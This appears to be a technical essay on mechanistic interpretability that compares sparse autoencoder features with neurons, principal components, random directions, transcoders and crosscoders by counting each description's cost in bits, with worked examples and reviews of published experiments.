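# Comparing sparse autoencoders with neurons, principal components, random directions, transcoders and crosscoders at equal description cost

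## What are the rival units, and how are they scored?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. For every token (a word or a piece of one), a layer of a language model produces a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Nobody can explain such a vector as a whole, so researchers split it into units, work out what each unit responds to, and explain a prediction by naming the active units. Since about 2023, they have usually used the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that rebuilds the vector from a few entries in a long learned list. They can also use the network's own neurons, which need no extra training, or principal components, which need only standard statistics. Transcoders and crosscoders are later variants of the SAE with different training targets.

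### The residual stream and the MLP block

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each token separately. Both blocks take their input from the vector through a linear projection and add their output back to it through another. The running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to a communication channel because all layers communicate through it and it does no processing itself. In this field, "reads from" and "writes to" the stream refer only to these linear maps.

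Inside the MLP block the computation runs

$$h = \phi(W_{\text{in}}\,x), \qquad y = W_{\text{out}}\,h .$$

Here $x$ is the input from the residual stream, $\phi$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately, $W_{\text{out}}$ is the down projection, and $y$ is the output that the block adds to the stream. The hidden vector $h$ typically has four times as many coordinates as $x$. (Many recent models use a gated variant, in which $h$ is the coordinate-by-coordinate product of two projections of $x$.) A neuron is one coordinate of $h$, after the nonlinearity and before the down projection. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier work instead used the coordinates of $y$ as the baseline for learned features. If $\phi$ can output negative values, a researcher may also split each neuron into two units, called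 signed neurons, one for its positive activations and one for its negative activations.

The difference between $h$ and $y$ matters because only $h$ has a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture encourages meaningful directions to line up with the coordinate axes. If we multiply every matrix that writes to the residual stream by a rotation $R$, and every matrix that reads from it by the inverse, the network still computes the same function. The stream's coordinates are therefore arbitrary, and so are those of $y$, which is added to the stream. Rotating $h$ generally does change what the network computes, because $\phi$ acts on each coordinate separately and so $\phi(Rh)$ generally differs from $R\,\phi(h)$. A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a single neuron stands for, though the answer may not be simple.

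Trained models don't quite fit this argument. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, extreme values were concentrated in 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates. They suspected the cause was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so treats the coordinate axes as special. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation, finding no privileged basis in the stream of a 12-million-parameter model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam. The alignment therefore looks like a by-product of training. Elhage and colleagues also found that transformers trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers performed as well as ordinary ones.

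### Polysemanticity and superposition

Many neurons respond to more than one kind of thing, which makes them a less obvious choice of unit. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. In the image classifier InceptionV1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

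The leading explanation is superposition, the subject of *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). A space of $d$ dimensions can contain only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are almost perpendicular. A network can therefore give more than $d$ concepts a direction each, with some interference, because activity along one direction shows up faintly along others. The interference is low if concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them are present on any one token.

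Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case. Two concepts, $c_1$ and $c_2$, are each present (value 1) with probability $p$, independently, and otherwise absent (value 0). The network has one dimension for both and stores $h = c_1 - c_2$. A decoder with a ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, reads back $c_1$ as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $c_2$ as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. It goes wrong only when both concepts are present and cancel out, which happens with probability $p^2$. The share of each concept's variance that it recovers is

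$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p},$$

or about 99% when $p$ is one in a hundred. The best linear decoder recovers half, however rare the concepts are. This is why an SAE has a nonlinearity in its encoder, and why a purely linear method cannot separate concepts in superposition.

Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they may seem, because a neuron can respond to several concepts without it. Shi and colleagues note that if two concepts lie along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both concepts even though the concepts' directions don't overlap. A better choice of axes would separate the concepts without adding units. Bricken and colleagues give another example, with one neuron that is either on or off and four mutually exclusive concepts, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the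 average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$; if it fires for two, the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two concepts, again without superposition. No dictionary could tell those two concepts apart from the neuron's output, which is identical for both. The case for learned dictionaries with more entries than dimensions thus depends on superposition explaining much of the polysemanticity in real networks.

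### One template for the units

A dictionary is the full set of units that a method can use, and its size is the width. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders share a single form. Leaving out constant terms, it is

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{x}_{\text{out}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z .$$

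An encoder maps a vector $x_{\text{in}}$ to a list of numbers, and the function $\sigma$ either passes each number through or sets it to zero. The result is a sparse code $z$. A decoder then estimates some target as a sum of its columns, weighted by the entries of $z$. Each entry of $z$ is a unit. Its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when it fires, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it contributes. Neurons, principal components and random directions fit this scheme loosely. The candidates differ in where they read, how they produce the code and where they write.

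| Unit | Reads from | Code | Writes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | MLP input | the network's own weights and nonlinearity | MLP output |
| Principal component | any activation vector | projection onto perpendicular axes | the same vector |
| Random direction | any activation vector | projection onto axes drawn at random | the same vector |
| SAE feature | any activation vector | learned and sparse | the same vector |
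| Transcoder feature | MLP input | learned and sparse | MLP output |
| Skip transcoder feature | MLP input | learned and sparse, beside a dense linear path | MLP output |
| Crosscoder feature | several layers or models | learned, sparse and shared | the same layers or models |
| Cross-layer transcoder feature | residual stream at one layer | learned and sparse | MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

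**Neurons.** The MLP block already fits the template. Neuron $i$ has activation $h_i$ and contributes $h_i$ times column $i$ of $W_{\text{out}}$ to the output. Keeping every neuron reproduces the block exactly, so error arises only when a researcher drops some neurons to shorten the description.

**Principal components.** Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction $v_1$ along which the activations vary most, then the direction $v_2$ of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. With $\mu$ as the mean activation, a description by $k$ components is

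$$\hat{x} = \mu + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(v_i \cdot (x-\mu)\big)\,v_i .$$

PCA gives at most as many components as there are dimensions. No linear method that uses the same $k$ directions for every token has a lower squared error, so PCA is a serious baseline for reconstruction. A researcher can instead pick the $k$ largest coefficients separately for each token, which is closer to what an SAE does.

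**Random directions.** A random direction is a Gaussian vector scaled to length one, $r = g/\|g\|$ with $g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$, so every direction is equally likely. Its activation is the projection $r \cdot x$. Random directions serve as a control, since if trained units score no better, training has added nothing that the score measures. A stricter control is an SAE with some of its weights frozen at random values.

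**SAE features.** Bricken and colleagues write the activation vector as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b) + b_e\big)_i ,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $b$ and $b_e$ are learned constants. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the activations $f_i$ (an L1 penalty), which pushes most of them to zero. For a layer of 512 neurons they trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. They preferred this simple encoder to stronger search algorithms partly because it resembles an MLP layer: a more powerful method might dig out structure that the network itself has no means of using. Later designs replace the ReLU. JumpReLU sets everything below a learned threshold to zero, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations, so that the experimenter fixes the number of active features in advance. An SAE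 can sit on the neurons, on the MLP output or on the residual stream. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) gives the lack of a privileged basis as a reason for not relying on the stream's own coordinates.

**Transcoder features.** A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but its training target is the MLP's output given the MLP's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, minimise

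$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) - b_{\text{dec}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z(x)\|_1, \qquad z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) .$$

An SAE feature on the MLP output usually combines very many neurons, so explaining what activates it means tracing back through all of them. A transcoder replaces the whole MLP block, so the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another in a later layer is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. This dot product is the same for every input, so it describes the network in general, not just its behaviour on one sentence.

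**Skip transcoder features.** Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, add a direct linear path:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2 .$$

When $k$ features are active, an ordinary transcoder acts on nearby inputs as a linear map of rank at most $k$, whereas the MLP acts as one of much higher rank. The skip term is dense and supplies the missing rank. Its weights number the square of the residual stream's width, and a count of active features omits them because they belong to no unit.

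**Crosscoder features.** Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, train one dictionary on several layers at once. With $a^l$ for the activations at layer $l$,

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^l_{\text{enc}}\,a^l + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^l = W^l_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^l_{\text{dec}} .$$

A crosscoder feature has one activation per token but a separate decoder vector for each layer, so its direction can differ between layers. The sparsity penalty multiplies the feature's activation by the summed lengths of those vectors, so a feature that spans many layers incurs a larger penalty. A crosscoder can also be trained across models instead of layers, which lets researchers look for features that two networks share. In the basic version, every feature reads from all the layers. In causal versions, a feature writes either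 to the layer it reads from and later ones, or only to later ones.

**Cross-layer transcoder features.** These combine the two previous ideas. In the version of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, features at layer $\ell$ read the residual stream $x^\ell$, and the estimate of each MLP output sums contributions from that layer and all earlier ones:

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'} .$$

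In a network of $L$ layers, each feature of the first layer has $L$ decoder vectors, so the number of weights grows much faster than the number of features. A fair measure of the dictionary's description length has to account for this.

### The measures

Bricken and colleagues set three criteria for a decomposition: people can tell when each unit fires, people can tell what it does downstream, and the units together account for a good part of what the layer does. Most common scores measure either the first or the third.

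Reconstruction error is the fraction of variance that a description fails to recover. For a target $t$ with mean $\bar{t}$ and estimate $\hat{t}$, it is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|t - \hat{t}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|t - \bar{t}\|^2} ,$$

and variance explained is one minus this. An error of 10% does not mean the same thing for every method. An SAE on the MLP output receives the very vector that it has to return, while a transcoder must work that vector out from the block's input. A low error also does not show that the units are the right ones. Tang and colleagues prove that, even when the activations really are sparse sums of concept directions, a dictionary can reach zero loss in their simplified version of the training problem without recovering any of those directions.

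Behavioural error measures how replacing part of a network affects its predictions. Dunefsky and colleagues run the original model on a large body of text and record its cross-entropy loss, the average negative log probability it gave to the true next token. They then replace the MLP with the transcoder, run the model again and measure the increase in loss. Other researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of predictions, which also reflects changes in the probabilities of tokens that did not come next. Behavioural error can disagree with reconstruction error, since a small missing component may matter a great deal to later layers and a large one may hardly affect them.

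The active count, or L0, is the average number of units that are nonzero on a token. It works well for SAEs but poorly for some of their rivals. Principal components are almost never exactly zero, and neither are neurons under the smooth nonlinearities of most language models, so the experimenter has to set a threshold or keep the top $k$. A crosscoder feature could be counted once, or once for every layer it writes to. L0 also doesn't account for width, although identifying 32 active units out of 131,072 takes more information than identifying 32 out of 512. Description cost, measured in bits, is an attempt to account for all of this in a single measure.

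For the legibility of single units, researchers mostly rely on auto-interpretation. One language model sees excerpts on which a unit fires and writes an explanation; a second model uses the explanation to predict where the unit fires. Paulo and colleagues showed their explainer 40 excerpts of 32 tokens per feature, drawn evenly from ten bands of activation strength, so that weak activations counted as much as strong ones. Four variants of the scoring recur:

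- In detection, the scorer reads whole excerpts and judges in which of them the unit was active.
- In fuzzing, the excerpts arrive with certain tokens highlighted, and the scorer judges whether the highlighted tokens fit the explanation.
- In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced for neurons in 2023, the scorer estimates the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation with the true values.
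- In a sort evaluation there is no written explanation. The scorer sees text that strongly activates each of two randomly chosen units and has to assign a further excerpt to one of them.

Paulo and colleagues used 50 activating and 50 non-activating excerpts for detection and fuzzing, so guessing scores 50%. The baseline for simulation is zero, and scores on one scale can't be converted to the other. All four variants concern when a unit fires, but Shi and colleagues note that the network may not use a feature even if it has a good description in words.

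Sparse probing tests whether a few units carry a property that people already care about, such as the sentiment or language of a text. The experimenter picks the units most relevant to that property, trains a simple classifier on them alone and records its accuracy. Another test counts how often feature absorption occurs, a fault described by Chanin and colleagues (2024) in which a general feature fails to fire on a case that a more specific feature covers. For example, a dictionary may contain one feature for words that start with L and another for the token "lion", and the first does not fire on "lion" even though its description says it should. SAEBench (Karvonen and colleagues, 2024) combines these two tests with variance explained, the increase in cross-entropy and several tasks that involve editing the model. Paulo and colleagues could not apply its unlearning and concept-erasure tasks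 to transcoders, because those tasks require units that hold all the information in the residual stream at a given position.

An ideal comparison would plot error against description cost for all eight kinds of unit, and would repeat the plot for each measure. No published study appears to have done this. The evidence comes from experiments on different models, and these experiments often compare only two or three kinds of unit. Can all eight be placed on one plot, and if so, do SAEs have the lowest error at equal description cost?

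## How can description cost be counted in bits?

To put all eight kinds of unit on one plot, we need a measure of cost that applies to all of them. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposed the bit. It treats an explanation as a message from a sender who can see a network's activations to a receiver who must rebuild them to within some tolerance. The cost of the explanation is the length of the message. This idea comes from the minimum description length (MDL) principle, a formal version of Occam's razor. Under this principle, the best of several models that account for the data equally well is the one that lets us write the data down in the fewest bits.

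### The two-part code

The message has two parts. The sender transmits the decoder once, and then, for every token, the code $z$, which states the active units and their strengths. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare this to sending a program's source code together with a compiler. The total length is

$$DL = |z|_{\text{bits}} + |\text{Dec}|_{\text{bits}} .$$

The first term, unlike the second, grows with the number of tokens, so the codes account for most of the total on a large body of text. The formula leaves out the encoder because the receiver does not need it. The tolerance can apply to either reconstruction error or behavioural error.

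A general-purpose compressor might well produce fewer bits than any SAE, but no part of its output would mean anything by itself. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a condition called independent additivity, which requires the explanation of a sum of features to be, at least approximately, the sum of the features' separate explanations. Without it, a reader would have to keep track of interactions between features, and a dictionary of 16,384 features has more than 100 million pairs. Every linear decoder meets the condition because each unit adds its own vector to the output regardless of the other units. Neurons, principal components and random directions therefore meet it too, so the condition gives SAEs no advantage over them.

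Independent additivity also means that the cost of a code is the sum of the costs of its units. If $L_0$ units out of a dictionary of $D$ are active, and each strength takes $B$ bits, then

$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits per token. The $\log_2 D$ bits identify a unit, in the way that 10 bits are enough to pick one item out of 1,024. This is an upper bound, partly because it treats all units as equally likely to fire. If the receiver knows how often unit $i$ takes each of its possible values, a good code needs on average only the entropy of that distribution,

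$$H(p_i) = -\sum_{z} p_i(z)\,\log_2 p_i(z) ,$$

which is small for a unit that is almost always silent.

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the bound to GPT-2, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. A public SAE for layer 8 has 25,000 features, with an average of 65 active per token. With 7 bits for each active feature's strength, the SAE code takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 coordinates directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376. At the other extreme, they consider a dictionary with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so only one unit is active at a time. They calculate that this one-hot code takes 13,993 bits.

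The last figure appears to be a mistake. The logarithm of that dictionary's size is about 1,999, so the formula gives $7 + 1{,}999 = 2{,}006$ bits, whereas 13,993 is 7 times 1,999. The SAE still gives the shortest description of the three, but by a smaller margin over the one-hot code.

Ayonrinde and colleagues note that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the SAE recovers only 93% of the variance and they count the other two codes as lossless. If the dense code were also allowed an error of 7% of the variance in each coordinate, it would need at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1/0.07) \approx 1.9$ bits per coordinate on average, given ideal coding, by a standard result of rate-distortion theory. That comes to about 1,470 bits for 768 coordinates, close to the SAE's 1,405. Both figures are upper bounds, so they don't show which code is shorter. But most of the apparent fourfold saving comes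 from allowing errors in the SAE code and not in the dense code.

Their experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, avoids this problem by holding the error fixed. They trained SAEs with many different widths and numbers of active features, and kept those that reached a mean squared error of 0.0150. They then rounded the activations as coarsely as they could without noticeably raising the error, which left roughly 5 bits per nonzero value, and computed the entropy of each code. Narrow SAEs with many active features had long descriptions because so many activation values had to be encoded, and their features looked like small fragments of digits. Very wide SAEs with few active features also had long descriptions, because identifying the active features took many bits, and their features looked like whole digits memorised from the data. The SAE with the shortest description was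 between these extremes, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

Judging by active count and error alone would have favoured the memorised digits, since a wide enough dictionary can always reduce the active count to one. The evidence that the shortest code is also the most meaningful is weaker. It comes from how a sample of features looked for one small set of images, and no language model was tested.

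### When a lower active count costs more bits

Wider SAEs tend to replace one feature with several narrower ones, which Bricken and colleagues named feature splitting. Some splits mark a real distinction, but others yield dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. Ayonrinde and colleagues use a toy example to show that splitting can reduce the number of active features even when it makes the description longer.

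Suppose two properties, A and B, are each either present or absent. One dictionary has a feature for A and a feature for B, and both fire when both properties are present. A second dictionary has three features that never fire together: one for A without B, one for B without A, and one for both. The two dictionaries rebuild the activations equally well. The average active count is $p_A + p_B$ for the first dictionary and $p_A + p_B - p_{AB}$ for the second, where $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_{AB}$ are the probabilities of A, B and both occurring, so the second has the lower count whenever $p_{AB} > 0$.

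Its cost in bits depends on how strongly the properties are correlated. Say each is present on 10% of tokens. If they are independent, both occur together on 1% of tokens, and the costs are

$$2H(0.1) \approx 0.938 \quad\text{and}\quad 2H(0.09) + H(0.01) \approx 0.954 ,$$

so splitting lowers the active count from 0.20 to 0.19 but lengthens the description. If they occur together on 8% of tokens, the unsplit dictionary still costs 0.938 bits and the split one only $2H(0.02) + H(0.08) \approx 0.685$. Here the combination is common enough to deserve its own feature.

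This reasoning depends on the entropies. Under the simpler bound, $L_0(B + \log_2 D)$, the split would give a shorter description in both cases if A and B belonged to a large dictionary, because one more entry hardly changes $\log_2 D$ while every saved activation removes about 20 bits. A study that uses the simpler bound therefore corrects for dictionary width but not for needless splitting.

Hierarchies produce a similar conflict. All birds are animals, so a sender could transmit "animal" first and mention "bird" only if "animal" is active. A conventional SAE that minimises its active count would instead learn "bird" and "animal other than a bird" as separate features. If 40% of inputs contain an animal and half of those are birds, the separate features take 1.44 bits per input and the hierarchical code takes 1.37, even though the hierarchical code has more active features on average (0.6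 against 0.4). Training an SAE for sparsity therefore does not necessarily produce the SAE dictionary with the lowest description cost.

### Pricing the rivals

The following example applies the formula to all the rivals as an illustration, not a reported result. Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight language model from Google, has 2,304 dimensions in its residual stream and 9,216 neurons in each MLP block. The example assigns 7 bits to each strength, plus 1 bit for the sign if the value can be negative. The last column of the table uses a more efficient index, explained below.

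| Description of one token | Dictionary | Bits per active unit | Total | Total, unordered index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 SAE or transcoder features | 16,384 | 7 + 14 | 1,344 | 1,048 |
| 64 signed neurons | 18,432 | 7 + 14.17 | 1,355 | 1,059 |
| 64 random directions | 16,384 | 7 + 1 + 14 | 1,408 | 1,112 |
| 64 principal components, chosen for each token | 2,304 | 7 + 1 + 11.17 | 1,227 | 930 |
| The first 168 principal components | 168 | 7 + 1 | 1,344 | 1,344 |
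| 64 crosscoder features, covering four layers | 16,384 | 7 + 14 | 1,344 | 1,048 |

Neurons and SAE features take almost the same number of bits to describe here. Splitting each neuron into a positive and a negative unit doubles the dictionary, which adds 1 bit to each index, the same as a separate sign would take. Sending all 9,216 neurons would need no index but would take 73,728 bits.

The first 168 principal components take as many bits as 64 SAE features. Their set and order never change, so the receiver already knows which component each number belongs to, and the sender can omit the 14-bit index that each SAE feature needs. Comparing PCA and an SAE at the same active count therefore gives PCA far fewer bits. If the sender instead picks the largest components for each token, it must send an index for each one, and the advantage mostly disappears. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse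 Autoencoders* (2026) tests both versions with 64 coefficients. By the bit counts used here, the fixed version takes 512 bits and the adaptive one 1,227.

The figure of 168 depends on two simplifications, one that makes it too low and one that makes it too high. The first is coding every component at a fixed 8 bits. Later components vary less than earlier ones, so they need fewer bits for the same absolute precision. For example, a component with a tenth of the spread needs about 3.3 fewer bits. Proper coding would therefore let PCA have more than 168 components. The second is that the simple formula for the index includes the order of the 64 active features, which the receiver doesn't need. Dropping the order saves $\log_2(64!) \approx 296$ bits and brings the SAE down to 1,048 bits, which is enough for only 131 principal components at 8 bits each.

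A crosscoder sends one code for several layers. In the table, 64 features describe four layers in 1,344 bits, or 336 bits per layer, whereas four separate SAEs with 64 active features each would take 5,376 bits. The 64 shared features may rebuild each layer less accurately than 64 dedicated ones, so the shorter code doesn't make the crosscoder four times better. At the same width, a crosscoder with 256 active features would need as many bits as the four SAEs combined. A cross-layer transcoder also saves bits on later layers, because a feature that has already fired can contribute to their outputs without a new entry in the code. A skip transcoder's features take as many bits as a transcoder's, but its linear path also requires the block's input.

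Equal bits make a fair comparison only at equal error, and different dictionaries rarely land on exactly the same error. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, deal with this by pricing the error as well. Their total for an activation vector $x$ at a permitted distortion $\delta$ is

$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(r) + \frac{1}{N}L(D) .$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to identify which $k$ of the $G$ units are active, ignoring their order. The second is the number needed to encode their strengths. The third is the number needed to correct the residual $r$, the part the units don't reconstruct, until the error is at most $\delta$. This term is larger for methods that reconstruct poorly. The last is the length of the dictionary itself, spread over $N$ tokens.

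They also base the acceptable distortion on how it affects tasks that use the activations. They gradually degraded the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, and measured how well a simple classifier trained on the intact activations still performed. Performance on classification and segmentation barely dropped until the share of variance recovered fell below about 80%, while depth estimation needed about 90%. These thresholds are more defensible than an arbitrary tolerance, though they apply to these tasks and this model.

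Fel and colleagues built dictionaries that group directions into blocks and switch each block on or off as a whole. At the 80% level, these needed fewer bits than an ordinary SAE at every width and sparsity they tried, and blocks of two to four directions needed the fewest. Most of the saving is in the index, which records which units are active. In the Gemma example, naming 64 features out of 16,384 takes about 600 bits, while naming 16 blocks of four takes about 148. The experiment covers images only, but it is a reason not to assume that single learned directions need the fewest bits.

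### The dictionary's share

The decoder of the example SAE has $16{,}384 \times 2{,}304$ weights, or about 604 million bits at 16 bits per weight. This adds about 60 bits per token over 10 million tokens, or 0.6 over a billion. Neurons add nothing, assuming the receiver already has the network, whose down projection serves as the decoder. A random dictionary adds almost nothing, since the sender can transmit the random seed and the receiver can regenerate the directions from it. The first 168 principal components add 0.6 bits per token over 10 million tokens.

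Dictionaries that cover several layers take more bits to describe. A crosscoder's decoder is as large as the decoders of separate SAEs of the same width combined, so it saves bits only on the code. The weights of a cross-layer transcoder can be a large part of its description cost. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so a cross-layer transcoder for it has $26 \times 27/2 = 351$ blocks of decoder weights, while separate transcoders would have 26. With 16,384 features per layer and the weights' bits spread over 10 million tokens, the 351 blocks add about 21,200 bits per token for the whole network. The codes, with 64 active features in each layer, add about 34,900.

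The right value of $N$ depends partly on what the dictionary is for. If it is meant to describe a network's behaviour over all its input, $N$ is enormous and the dictionary adds almost nothing per token. If a researcher wants to explain a passage of 1,000 tokens and has no other use for the dictionary, the example SAE adds about 604,000 bits per token, and neurons give a much shorter description. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) counts only the code, not the dictionary, because it assumes that the sender and receiver agree on the SAE's parameters beforehand.

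If we don't count the bits needed to send the dictionary, a lookup table can beat an SAE. Suppose a dictionary stores the activation vector of each of 10 million tokens. Naming the right entry takes about 23 bits, far fewer than the SAE's 1,344, and the reconstruction is nearly perfect. But each entry takes $2{,}304 \times 16 = 36{,}864$ bits to send and is useful only once. If we count those bits, the lookup table has by far the longest description of all the options. If we don't, we need another way to exclude it, such as testing on tokens that were not used to build it.

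### The free encoder

The receiver needs only the decoder, so the sender may use any method to find the code. This matters because an SAE's own encoder does not generally find the best code for its dictionary. The encoder applies one quick learned rule to all inputs instead of searching for the best combination of features for each one, and the resulting shortfall is called the amortisation gap.

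*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the amortisation gap exists under fairly general conditions. The proof assumes that $N$ concepts, of which at most $K \geq 2$ are active at once, share a space of $M < N$ dimensions, and that $M is large enough for the active concepts to be recoverable in principle. An SAE encoder first applies a linear map to the $M$-dimensional vector. The result spans at most $M$ dimensions, while the true codes span $N$, and a nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately cannot make up for the missing dimensions. The theorem covers all possible combinations of up to $K$ concepts, so an SAE might still do well on the combinations that actually occur.

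O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 features on layer 9 of GPT-2 small. The first was an ordinary SAE, the second had an encoder with a hidden layer, and the third used sparse coding, which searches for a code by making small improvements over 100 steps for each batch. The bits in the table come from the simple formula, not from their paper, and assume 7 bits per strength, plus a sign bit for sparse coding.

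| Encoder | Reconstruction error | Active count | Approximate bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 750 |
| With a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 655 |
| Sparse coding | 0.070 | 18.6 | 410 |

The encoder with a hidden layer has lower error and a lower description cost than the ordinary SAE. Sparse coding nearly halves the description cost but has somewhat higher error. Its active count is less certain because none of its values were exactly zero, and O'Neill and colleagues discarded those below $10^{-5}$. Each method learned its own dictionary, so the encoder alone may not explain the differences.

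O'Neill and colleagues consider Bricken and colleagues' preference for a simple encoder too restrictive, because many layers of computation produce the activations. Their automated test of legibility partly supports them, since features from the encoder with a hidden layer had a median score of 0.83, against about 0.6 for the other two methods. However, the test used only each feature's strongest activations and, like any auto-interpretation score, cannot show that the network uses the feature.

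Leaving the encoder out of the bit count causes two problems when comparing kinds of unit. First, an SAE's place on the plot depends on its encoder as well as its dictionary, so another kind of unit could do worse than one SAE and better than a second, even if the two SAEs have equally good dictionaries. Second, explaining why a feature fired requires the encoder. Including the example SAE's encoder would roughly double the dictionary's share, to 120 bits per token over 10 million tokens. For neurons, the corresponding weights are already part of the network.

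### Bits and human effort

The 168 principal components and the 64 SAE features in the example take the same number of bits to describe, but a reader would probably not find them equally easy to follow. The reader has to follow 168 labels per token for the components and only 64 for the SAE. However, someone must first write 16,384 explanations for the SAE's features, compared with 168 for the components. The bit formula doesn't count the work of reading the labels or writing the explanations.

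Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, distinguish the length of a description, including the parts and how they fit together, from the effort of matching those parts to concepts that a particular reader already has. Switching to a shorter set of parts improves the explanation only if the length falls by at least as much as the effort rises. They conjecture that the two usually fall together, because the regularities that a network uses are often ones that people use too. The effort varies from reader to reader, so it can't be measured from the network alone.

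Mencattini and colleagues give a reason to expect a conflict between matching single concepts and achieving low error with few active features. They use artificial data with known concepts and measure how far each SAE feature is from its closest concept. If two concepts often occur together, an SAE with a limited active count can reduce its error by giving them a joint feature. In one small experiment, they trained an SAE with three features, two of them active at a time, on data with four concepts. The features nearly matched single concepts at first, but rotated towards mixtures as training reduced the error. More generally, they prove that a stricter limit on mixing never improves the best achievable combination of active count and error, and often worsens it.

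This agrees with the splitting example, where a joint feature for A and B took fewer bits because the two were strongly correlated. Minimising bits discourages needless splitting, but it can also encourage features that cover several concepts. Low error at a given number of bits is therefore not evidence that the units are easy to interpret.

### Activations or computation?

So far the message has described activations, which are the results of a network's computations. A short list of the features active before and after an MLP block does not show how the block turned the first set into the second. Researchers working on parameter decomposition try to shorten the description of the computations themselves.

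Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, so that only a few components are needed for any given input. They apply nearly the same formula. If there are $C$ components, and $\alpha$ is the number of bits per strength, an input costs

$$\sum_{c\ \text{active}} \Big(\log_2 C + \alpha \sum_l \text{rank}(P_{c,l})\Big)$$

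bits, where $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ that lies in weight matrix $l$, and its rank measures how many independent directions it acts on. Two rank-one components that always act together cost $2\log_2 C + 2\alpha$ bits separately and $\log_2 C + 2\alpha$ if merged, the same saving on the index that Fel and colleagues obtain from blocks. Braun and colleagues regard a neuron-by-neuron account of a network as perfectly accurate but needlessly long. Their method recovered the known mechanisms in three toy models, up to small errors.

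Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They use a version of the lookup table to show that a short description of the weights can be useless too. One could invent a separate component for each input, tailored to give exactly the right output, and add one last component so that the total matches the real weights. Each input would then need only one component, but the components would have nothing to do with how the network works. To exclude such cases, they require that the output stay the same when any combination of the supposedly unused components is removed. Their own decomposition only partly meets this requirement. When an optimiser searched for the most damaging combination, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after about 20 steps and 40.2 after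 320.

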